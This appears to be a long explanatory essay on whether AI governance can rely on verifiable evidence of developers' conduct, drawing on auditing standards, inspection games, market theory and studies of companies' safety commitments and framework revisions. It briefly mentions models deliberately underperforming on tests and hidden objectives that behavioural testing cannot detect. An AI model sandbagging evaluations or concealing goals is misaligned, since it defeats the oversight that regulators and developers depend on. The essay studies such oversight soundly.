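# Can AI governance rest on verifiable evidence of conduct rather than stated policy or intentions?

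## What would it mean to govern AI by evidence of conduct?

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and procedures that governments, companies and other organisations use to decide how people may build and use artificial intelligence, and to enforce those decisions. Much of it concerns developers, the companies that train AI models, and especially frontier developers, which train the most capable ones. Governments worry that these models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could act against the wishes of the people running them. Developers have responded mostly by publishing pledges, reports on their own tests, and safety frameworks, which list the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can seldom check these documents against what happened inside the company, so some researchers and policymakers want AI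 rules to rest on evidence of what developers and their systems did.

### One rule and four things to look at

Suppose a rule requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. A regulator who wants to know whether a developer followed it could look at the developer's intention, meaning what its managers plan to do about testing, or at its stated policy, meaning what it has said it does or will do. She could also look at its conduct, which includes whether staff ran the tests, on which model, how hard they tried, and whether they finished before the launch. Or she could examine the model's behaviour instead of the company's, by giving the model dangerous requests herself.

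Whether the developer kept this rule depends only on what it did. A company can sincerely intend to test and then run out of time. It can also publish a testing policy that its product teams never follow. Researchers who study organisations call this decoupling, which *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working on generative AI, defines as a gap between an organisation's stated principle or policy and its daily practice. Unclear mandates, or performance targets that leave out the policy, are enough to cause decoupling even when nobody acts in bad faith.

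A developer's claim that it tested a model before release can be true even if the test was weak and was run on an earlier version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines what one country would need in order to believe another country's test results. The tested model has to be the model of interest, the process has to protect both sides' secrets, and the test has to measure what it is supposed to measure. The first condition can fail because developers often modify a model after outside testers see it and before customers get it. The test can also understate what a model can do if the testers lacked time or access, or if the developer or the model underperformed on purpose.

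A developer can also keep the rule perfectly without making anyone safer. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, where an organisation does what it promised but the activity has little to do with the goal. They think the means–ends gap is now more common and more consequential. They also warn that when organisations monitor activities whose connection to the goal is unclear, internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources are diverted from the core purpose. A regulator that governs by evidence of conduct could therefore have flawless proof that a company carried out a useless procedure.

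### The developer and the system

The rule in the example places a requirement on a company, but its purpose concerns an AI system. It is easy to mistake facts about the company for facts about the system, or the reverse.

A regulator who finds that a released model refuses every dangerous request she tries still cannot tell whether the developer tested it thoroughly or skipped the tests and was lucky. She also cannot learn from the public product what else the company is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that checks made through a website or a programming interface would miss non-public uses, such as large disinformation operations, cyberattacks or unsafe research. Evidence that a developer is careful does not prove that its model is safe either, because a developer with conscientious staff and immaculate records can release a model that misbehaves in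 a situation nobody thought to test.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company's risk from one component, such as a single model. They argue that risk comes from the interaction between digital systems, computing hardware and the way the company makes decisions. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, had already divided auditing along similar lines, into governance audits of the company, model audits before release, and application audits of the products that others build on the model, with the results of each informing the others. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a narrower scope, in which a finding applies only to a defined service under stated conditions and never carries over to a developer,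 a model family or a brand. For example, the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check.

The two kinds of evidence are still related, since a regulator who knows how the tests were run can put more weight on their results. But careful testing shows that a model is safe only if the tests would have caught the danger, and that requires separate evidence.

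### Verification and evaluation

Evidence of conduct comes from two activities, evaluation and verification. Evaluation measures or characterises something, such as what a model can do. Verification checks a claim, such as a company's statement that it tested a particular model in March and got particular results. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) calls the first activity "assessment" and illustrates the difference with training data. Assessment finds out what kind of data went into a model, while verification confirms or refutes a developer's claim that it trained a given model on a given dataset.

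Here verification means checking a specific claim against evidence that does not depend on the word of the party making it. A developer's own tests, however good, are therefore evaluation but not verification. Nobody can verify that a company "takes safety seriously", because no finding would count against that claim. Rules can be too vague to check as well. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a legal provision as one on evaluation or verification only if it specifies who must measure or check and what they must examine, which excludes a duty to hold an annual audit that does not say what to audit.

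Verification also has to protect secrets. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes an ideal scheme that shows one actor that another is following the agreed rules while keeping both actors' most important secrets secure. The need for secrecy is a large part of what makes verification difficult in AI, because the best evidence (the model's internal parameters, the code and the training data) is also what a company most wants to keep from its rivals.

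### What makes evidence verifiable

Financial auditors have long had to decide which evidence to believe, and their criteria carry over well to AI governance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, sets out these criteria in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence.

The most obvious factor in the reliability of evidence is the independence of its source. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than second-hand evidence. The auditor may question the company's staff, but under the standard this is never enough on its own.

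Anyone relying on the evidence also needs to be able to trace the record back to the event. The PCAOB prefers original documents to copies. When a company hands over electronic information that it received from someone else, the auditor has to understand how the company received and processed it, and test either whether the company altered it or whether the company's controls over it work. For a test of an AI model, this means tracing the published percentage back through the scoring and the prompts to a particular version of the model. If any of those steps can't be traced, the percentage may describe a different model.

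Completeness is harder to verify. Rockwood, a former lawyer at the International Atomic Energy Agency, recounts in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that for about twenty years the agency concentrated on checking the nuclear material that states declared, at the sites they declared. Since the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, it has insisted on verifying both that a state's declaration is correct and that it leaves nothing out. A developer that publishes ten accurate test results and withholds an eleventh has made a correct but incomplete declaration. No inspector can be certain that nothing has been withheld, as Hans Blix, then head of the agency, conceded about undeclared nuclear activities. But inspectors can look for signs of such activities. By 2003 a search in Iraq had found none, which allowed the agency to conclude with high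 confidence, and correctly, that Iraq had not resumed its programme.

Finally, someone else should be able to repeat the check, which auditors call reperformance. Watching a process once gives limited evidence, because it covers only one moment and people may work differently when watched. For AI, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier rerun a sample of the developer's reported tests, or repeat them on the public version of the model to see whether it performs like the one the developer tested.

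One of the four kinds of evidence a developer can offer that it tested its model before release is an attestation, a record signed by a machine. A chip computes a short fingerprint of the model and the code it is running, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware. An inspector can confirm that the tested model is the one customers use by checking that their fingerprints match.

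| Evidence | Independent source | Chain from event to record | Completeness | Repeatable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Weakest: the developer vouches for itself | Weakest: no link to any record | Weakest: one chosen fact | Weakest: seldom specific enough to repeat |
| Self-written report | Weakest, for the same reason | Weak: readers cannot trace a figure back to a log | Weak: the developer decides what to leave out | Middling: possible if outsiders have the method and the model |
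| Outside audit | Strongest, if the auditor does not depend on the developer | Strong, if the auditor sees the original logs | Strongest, if the auditor may look beyond what the developer offers | Strong: the auditor can run tests again |
| Signed machine record | Strong: a chip produces it, though usually on the developer's premises | Strongest: any change to the model breaks the match | Weak: covers only the computers that sign | Strongest for the record itself: anyone with the matching public key can check the signature |

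The press statement is the weakest evidence on every criterion. The self-written report is better, mainly because it gives outsiders something to try to reproduce, but Scher and Thiergart still rate self-reported evaluations as providing "very little confidence" on their own. Neither the audit nor the signed record is better overall. A signature can establish that a given test ran on a given model, but not that the test was good or that no untested model is running elsewhere. An auditor can look into both, but only with access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, company statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors may be credible but often lack access. Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers hardware-backed proof possible today only at limited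 scale and for computations of low sensitivity.

### From principles to laws

The demand for evidence grew out of disappointment with ethics principles. By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published principles that were similar to one another and not binding. Companies added toolkits and documentation, but *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) found it still unclear whether they implemented any of this or tied it to concrete outcomes.

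*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes, is the standard statement of the case for relying on evidence. It compares AI with air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around an aeroplane rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety. For AI, the report proposes relying on "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements for which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear on how likely they are to be true. This is a looser standard than mathematical proof. The report's examples of developers' claims range from "we will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which an auditor could check, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which is almost impossible to check as worded. To make more claims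 checkable, the report recommends measures in institutions (outside audits, shared reports of incidents), software (audit trails) and hardware (secure chips, precise accounting of computing power).

The report accordingly defines trust as confidence in another party's claims, based on evidence about the accuracy of those claims or related ones. A developer is trustworthy if it routinely supplies enough such evidence. This definition is deliberately narrow. The report also cites a broader one, adapted from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, in which trusting someone means thinking them likely enough to act beneficially, or at least harmlessly, to be worth cooperating with. A good reputation or a well-designed institution might justify this broader trust even if no one has checked any claims.

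Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote in a footnote to their summary that being able to verify developers' claims would not by itself ensure responsible development. They added that "not all important claims admit verification", and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Elsewhere they wrote that whether a developer deserves trust also depends partly on its values, its willingness to involve the people it affects, and the redress it offers them.

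Safety frameworks came next, from 2023 onwards. That year, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, developers agreed voluntary commitments with the British government. Testing models for dangers was central to those commitments, according to Reuel and colleagues. A framework improves on a list of principles because it can name a test, a threshold and a consequence, which others can then check. Laws have since begun to refer to such documents. In *The EU AI Act Has Teeth Now Comes the Hard Part*, ISACA presents the latest phase of the European Union's AI law as the beginning of the end for organisations that describe responsible AI without demonstrating it. ISACA is a professional body whose members include IT auditors, so it has an interest in that being true.

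### A strong thesis and a moderate one

The strong thesis is that only verifiable conduct counts. SiliconANGLE's title *AI policy without proof is just politics* (2025) could serve as its slogan. A regulator should give no weight to what a developer intends or announces, and a rule that no outsider can check governs no one. This view is clear and hard to game, since a developer gains nothing by wording its policies better. But some of the claims people care about most are claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot establish such claims, however well they are done. If so, someone who holds the strong thesis must either say that rules about hidden objectives govern no one or replace them with rules about something checkable.

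The moderate thesis is that stated policy counts only as far as outsiders can check it. It gives some weight to a sentence in a framework that names a test, a threshold and a date, because outsiders could catch the developer failing to follow it, and no weight to a sentence about taking safety seriously. Brundage, Avin and colleagues come close to this position. They wanted confidence to be proportionate to the available evidence, and they saw a use even for codes of ethics, which set criteria that the developer concedes are fair for judging its behaviour.

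The strong and moderate theses differ on how a regulator should treat a precise testing policy that a developer has published but nobody has yet checked. Under the strong thesis, the policy is of no value to the regulator until the evidence comes in. Under the moderate thesis, it already has some value, provided that someone could actually check it and the developer would face consequences for failing.

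## Why might a rule without evidence fail to govern?

The strong and moderate theses agree that a rule nobody could ever check has no force. Irons, in *You Cannot Govern What You Cannot Prove*, puts it as a slogan: "Rules without evidence are wishes". The post promotes Irons's own audit-record product and a crypto token, so it lends the claim no support, but the slogan does have a serious argument behind it:

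1. Developers sometimes gain by breaking a rule.
2. A developer that would gain by breaking a rule keeps it only if breaking it is costly enough.
3. Nobody can impose that cost without showing that the developer broke the rule.
4. Showing this takes evidence that does not depend on the developer's word.

Therefore, without such evidence, a rule does not govern a developer that would gain by breaking it.

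This conclusion is narrower than the slogan because it covers only developers who would gain from breaking the rule. The argument considers only punishment, but missing evidence can also keep buyers from rewarding careful developers and rivals from trusting each other to hold back.

### Deterrence

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) treats lawbreaking as an economic choice, in which people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. For a company that cares only about money, obeying a rule pays when the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, is at least the gain from breaking the rule.

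Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a required safety test and launching early, and the penalty for skipping it is $200 million. Skipping the test is profitable on average unless the chance of the penalty is at least 25%, because a quarter of $200 million is $50 million. If the chance is only 5%, the expected penalty is $10 million, and the developer gains $40 million on average by skipping the test. At those odds, the government would have to raise the penalty to $1 billion to deter the developer.

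These figures assume that the developer keeps its $50 million even if the regulator catches it. If the regulator also takes that money, the chance of being caught needed to deter the developer falls to 20%. A 5% chance still deters any developer that stands to gain less than $10 million. A rule backed by weak evidence can therefore govern developers with little to gain from breaking it, but the regulator is probably worried about those with a lot to gain.

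*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how such a chance might arise. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls (the internal safeguards that a rule requires) and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any particular deficient control is then 32% per audit, which would be enough in the example above. But if the company hides its problems so well that the auditor spots only one in eight deficiencies in the inspected controls, the chance drops to 5%. At that rate, it would take six annual audits for the cumulative chance to pass 25%, and by then the model would be long obsolete. The paper recommends raising auditors' detection rate or targeting their inspections better, rather than hiring more auditors.

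In Becker's formula, for a company that cares only about money, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance matters more, but adds that none of the prominent theories explains why. For companies, one reason may be that getting caught brings a loss beyond the fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes such a loss in its version of the formula. A higher chance of detection raises both the expected fine and the other expected loss, whereas a higher fine raises only the expected fine.

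### The inspection game

The chance of detection, treated so far as fixed, depends on how often the regulator chooses to inspect. Inspections cost money, and the developer adjusts to what the regulator does. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) explains it with ticket checks on public transport in Munich.

Fare inspection is stable only when inspectors check a random share of passengers and a small share of passengers dodge the fare. If inspectors check every passenger, everyone buys a ticket, so the inspectors collect no fines and the operator has a reason to cut back on them. If they check nobody, passengers stop paying, and the operator has a reason to send the inspectors out again.

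The share that inspectors check equals the fare divided by the fine. At that share, paying and dodging cost a passenger the same on average. For the developer with $50 million to gain and a $200 million penalty, the share is again 25%, provided an inspection always finds the skipped test. The regulator could therefore remove the incentive to cheat by inspecting one launch in four. This favours the moderate thesis, because a testing policy can affect what a developer does before anyone checks it, if a check is likely enough.

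Inspections have to be unpredictable. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the real figures for Munich roughly fitted the formula, and suspected that the inspectors lost money partly because habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise them. A developer that knows which model the regulator will examine, and in which week, has the same advantage.

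The share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, because the operator keeps the fines. A safety regulator doesn't inspect to raise revenue, so for AI the value it places on catching a violation replaces the fine in this calculation. If that value is $200 million and an inspection costs $10 million, 5% of developers cheat, and halving the cost of an inspection halves the cheating. Raising the penalty on developers doesn't reduce cheating in this model once both sides have adjusted, because the regulator inspects less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of an auditor checking an AI system's work, and notes that researchers have debated whether this "paradox of penalties" holds when the game is repeated or has more players. If it does, making evidence cheaper would reduce cheating more than raising fines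 would.

A regulator can also escape the cycle by committing to inspections in advance. Avenhaus shows, for arms control, that an inspector who credibly announces a strong enough inspection strategy can get full compliance. A law could make the announcement credible by requiring random inspections at a fixed rate, whether or not recent ones found violations.

### Buyers who cannot tell careful from careless

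Deterrence needs an authority that punishes. Without one, buyers might still reward careful developers, but only if they can tell which developers are careful. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes what happens when buyers can't judge quality. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon and the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who withdraw them, and the average quality of the remaining cars falls.

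In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars with a quality below 1. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, who therefore refuses to pay 1. The same happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

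AI products do sell, so nothing that drastic has happened to them. The milder prediction is that developers earn nothing extra by being careful. A developer that spends six weeks on testing pays for all of it, but the benefit goes mostly to the reputation of AI products in general, which its careless rivals share.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on 330 people in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. Participants could judge a case themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Some participants also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. When six of the ten systems were lemons, picking one with a high score raised the chance of getting a good system from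 40% to 67%. The scores improved people's decisions enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, so even quite misleading evidence was useful. They helped less when nine of the ten systems were lemons, because three in four high-scoring systems were then lemons. Another group could see which systems were good, yet handed over only about 58% of their decisions and earned about 20% less than they could have, so buyers may not fully reward quality even when they can see it.

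The participants were also choosing systems that would help or hurt them personally. Much of the care that governments want from AI developers protects people other than the buyer, such as the victims of a cyberattack. A buyer might know which developer is careful and still choose a cheaper one. Evidence therefore solves the lemons problem only for the kinds of care that buyers want to pay for.

If buyers do want to pay for care, careful developers have a reason to provide evidence even without a rule. As Erlei and colleagues explain, economists expect all but the worst sellers to disclose their quality when it is verifiable and disclosure is free. The best sellers disclose first, then the next best follow so that buyers don't lump them in with the rest, and so on in a process called "unraveling". In practice, sellers often disclose selectively, make bad news hard to find or make their products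 hard to compare.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more optimistic about reputation. Amodei runs Anthropic, a frontier developer, and asks new recruits who came because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible. It also fits Akerlof's theory, since the practice has to be visible to benefit the company. But recruits respond to what a company is known for, and a company can become known for a practice by announcing it.

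### Rivals who cannot see each other

A developer or state willing to restrain itself may still refuse to do so alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that companies under a rule want their rivals to be under it too, and that countries may decline to regulate their own companies unless they can see other countries regulating theirs. This is an assurance problem, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing but would rather race than be the only one to hold back.

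For example, suppose two developers each value mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other holds back at 3, both racing at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. Each expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If each puts that chance at 60%, both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If evidence raised both estimates to 70%, both would hold back, even without a penalty for racing.

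If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does, and proof that a rival is holding back only reveals an opportunity to overtake it. Evidence then helps only if there is also a penalty for racing. Whether evidence is enough without a penalty therefore depends on which of these games the developers or states are playing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is the first kind, in which a state would break an agreement only if it believed another state was breaking it. On this view, verification might be needed mainly to establish initial trust, which would then grow as states saw each other keeping the treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) takes the temptation to advance in secret more seriously, and requires monitoring that is strong enough to deter cheating and cheap enough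 for both sides to accept.

People at the frontier developers mostly describe their situation as an assurance problem. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of their employees wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic has changed its policy for this reason. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI, identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification.

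The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes one commitment depend on evidence about rivals. If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed its competitors' efforts to reduce risk, delaying its own models if necessary. The policy acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell whether such conditions hold, and that the company may pause in other circumstances too. OpenAI, by contrast, may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). If nobody knows what rivals are doing, Anthropic's extra commitment does not take effect, while OpenAI's requirements stay in place.

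A company that simply wanted to race could offer the same explanation, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. One test is to supply the missing evidence and see whether the company then slows down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier developer give outside evaluators employee-like access. He calls this the key step for making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and commits Anthropic to it without waiting for the others.

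### Do the premises hold?

According to Avenhaus, arms-control officials have long complained that analysts assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. He replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what it would gain by cheating. His reply defends the method well, but it doesn't show that anyone is tempted to cheat. A developer might run a required test even without inspections, because the test also catches faults that annoy customers. Inspections would then add only costs and false alarms. Temptation is most plausible for rules that slow a developer down, given the pressure that the employees describe. Companies also break rules without anyone deciding to, as happens in decoupling, and a penalty prevents this only indirectly, by giving managers a reason to check on their own staff.

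A developer tempted to break a rule may also obey it out of conscience or respect for the law, even without enforcement. But outsiders would find it hard to know which developers would do so.

A developer can be punished without anyone showing that it broke a rule. Customers can leave because of a rumour, and a state can abandon a treaty on a suspicion. But punishment deters only if it falls more heavily on those who break the rule. If the regulator wrongly imposes the $200 million penalty on 5% of the developers that ran the test, obeying carries an expected penalty of $10 million, so the chance of punishing a developer that skipped the test has to rise from 25% to 30%. In this example the gap between the two chances must always be at least 25 percentage points, and a regulator can't create that gap without some way to tell which developers ran the test. The premise that punishment requires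 evidence therefore holds if it means punishing the right developers.

Regulators also need independent evidence, but they don't always have to look for it. Former employees talk, documents leak, and some violations are obvious to any customer. However, customers usually can't tell that a developer skipped a safety test, and this may stay hidden until the model causes harm.

Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that evidence is necessary. The probability in Becker's model is the probability of conviction, which requires someone to act on what the inspectors find. If a regulator can prove every violation but penalizes only one in twenty, that probability is again 5%, and the developer skips the test.

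Finally, some rules work by helping people coordinate, without threatening anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a coordination game in which two firms can settle into a good or a bad arrangement, and a statute removes the bad one. A common format for reporting AI incidents might work like this, since each developer benefits from using the format that everyone else can read. Public statements can also change behaviour by informing people. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Developers could learn from it that people at rival companies shared their worry, before anyone had verified anything. But coordination is not enough when a developer benefits from breaking the rule. Developers may adopt a common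 format for incident reports and still not report an embarrassing incident.

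## Have AI companies done what they said they would?

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined the following July. Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. These included attacking their own models before release to find dangers, guarding the models' weights (the learned numbers a thief could use to run the model), rewarding outsiders who reported flaws, and helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound.

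In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on the original wording. They answered the questions for all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

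OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average score was 52% overall but only 17% for the security of model weights, on which 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The scores can't show that the companies kept about half of their promises. A company got a point only if the researchers found public documents showing that it had done what the question asked, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it scored the same as one that broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything to the public. Companies also have a good reason not to publish a detailed account of how they protect model weights, because it would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company had answered each question about weights in public, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

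How much we can infer from a company's silence depends on what it promised. A reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so the eight companies that scored zero on that commitment probably weren't offering one. But a programme for catching disloyal employees can work in secret. Anthropic was the only company to disclose such a programme, but that doesn't show that the other 15 had none.

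The scores can also overstate companies' compliance. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they had no models that produced any. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Vague wording also made the commitments easier to meet. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, argued in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments. He said even a reward scheme that excluded many flaws in the models themselves would arguably comply.

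Earning a point also doesn't show that the promise made any difference. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which a company trying to sell a model would do anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may make companies more careful, but the members are also mostly large developers, to which the commitments applied more directly. Some of the other signatories hardly train models.

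### Falling transparency

Scores like these depend on what companies choose to publish, and companies may be publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, including training data, risks and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Some of this fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition was the first to change the original questions, as the research institute Stanford HAI points out, and the first to include Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and new questions probably don't explain all of a drop that large.

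The 13 companies fell into a top group that scored around 75, a middle group around 35 and a bottom group around 15 (Stanford University, 2025). If a few companies can disclose three-quarters of what the researchers ask for, the nature of the business can't fully explain why others disclose so little. But the top scorer was IBM, and a company racing to build the most capable model may have more to lose by disclosing its methods.

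### Promises too vague to break

Safety frameworks ought to be easier to check than the White House commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best features of all 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores considerably by copying one another.

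The companies lost marks for vague wording that makes their conduct hard to check. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions like pausing development, and thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent assessment, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to early June 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. xAI got a D, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The grades are averages of the experts' opinions and don't reflect the published frameworks alone. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have no published framework, and the institute attributes their grades largely to the regulations they face in China.

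Neither set of scores shows whether companies follow their frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of compliance are still limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard external audit exists.

### Promises that change

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

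Most changes to developers' frameworks are smaller than dropping a pledge to pause, and easier to miss. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often developers tell readers about changes to their frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published to explain its revisions. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. From these, Zhu took 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them.

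A change is material, under Zhu's rules, if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result. Zhu then asked what someone would learn from reading only the developer's own account of the revision. A change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the general class it belongs to, without saying what happened to it. It is silent if the account doesn't point to it even in general terms. The silent revision rate, on the strict count, is:

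(silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

xAI published no account of its four revisions, which leaves eight pairs. They contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The strict rate is therefore 252 ÷ 392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%.

Google DeepMind made its threshold for AI that speeds up research and development less specific, a change that a reader could miss. An earlier version of the company's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The later version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, although the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

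When developers changed an existing commitment, they usually weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) were of these kinds. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If those count as changes too, the share falls to just under half, although a new commitment may be worth less than an existing one.

Developers were also less likely to disclose weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings had the higher silent share in seven of the eight pairs. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, at least seven would go this way about one time in 28, so the pattern is probably real, but eight pairs are too few to be sure. Zhu doesn't claim that anyone hid anything. The people who write these accounts may be keener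 to describe what they have added.

The 64% is best treated as approximate. Zhu worked alone, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. All the other coders were versions of Claude, a model made by Anthropic, whose framework is in the sample. Two Claude models that had taken no part in the earlier coding agreed closely with Zhu about which commitments had changed and in which direction. Their agreement with Zhu about whether the developer had announced the change was much lower, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. On the same sample, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%.

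The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides a document. Suppose a company announces that it has changed its security commitments, and five sentences have changed. Counting by sentence gives five partly announced changes, while counting by section gives one. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49%. The study also had no other industry for comparison, so it can't show whether AI developers are unusually quiet about their revisions.

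The 64% also leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Zhu counts their rate as zero because readers can see every change. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline marked all five material changes. Two of them would have been silent on the strict count if Anthropic had published only the written summaries. Developers could easily fix most of this problem by publishing redlines, which take almost no effort to produce. But Anthropic didn't publish one for its largest revision, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent on the strict count.

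### Promises compared with actions

In a few cases, outsiders have been able to compare a specific promise with what the company did. Several of these cases come from the Midas Project, a watchdog that looks for violations, so they can't show how common violations are.

The clearest case is xAI's. In a framework published in August 2025, xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models tell the truth. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher describes a limit with no such exception, and if that is right, xAI broke its promise. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the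 time. That could mean that the limit had begun to work, or that xAI had learned how to pass the test.

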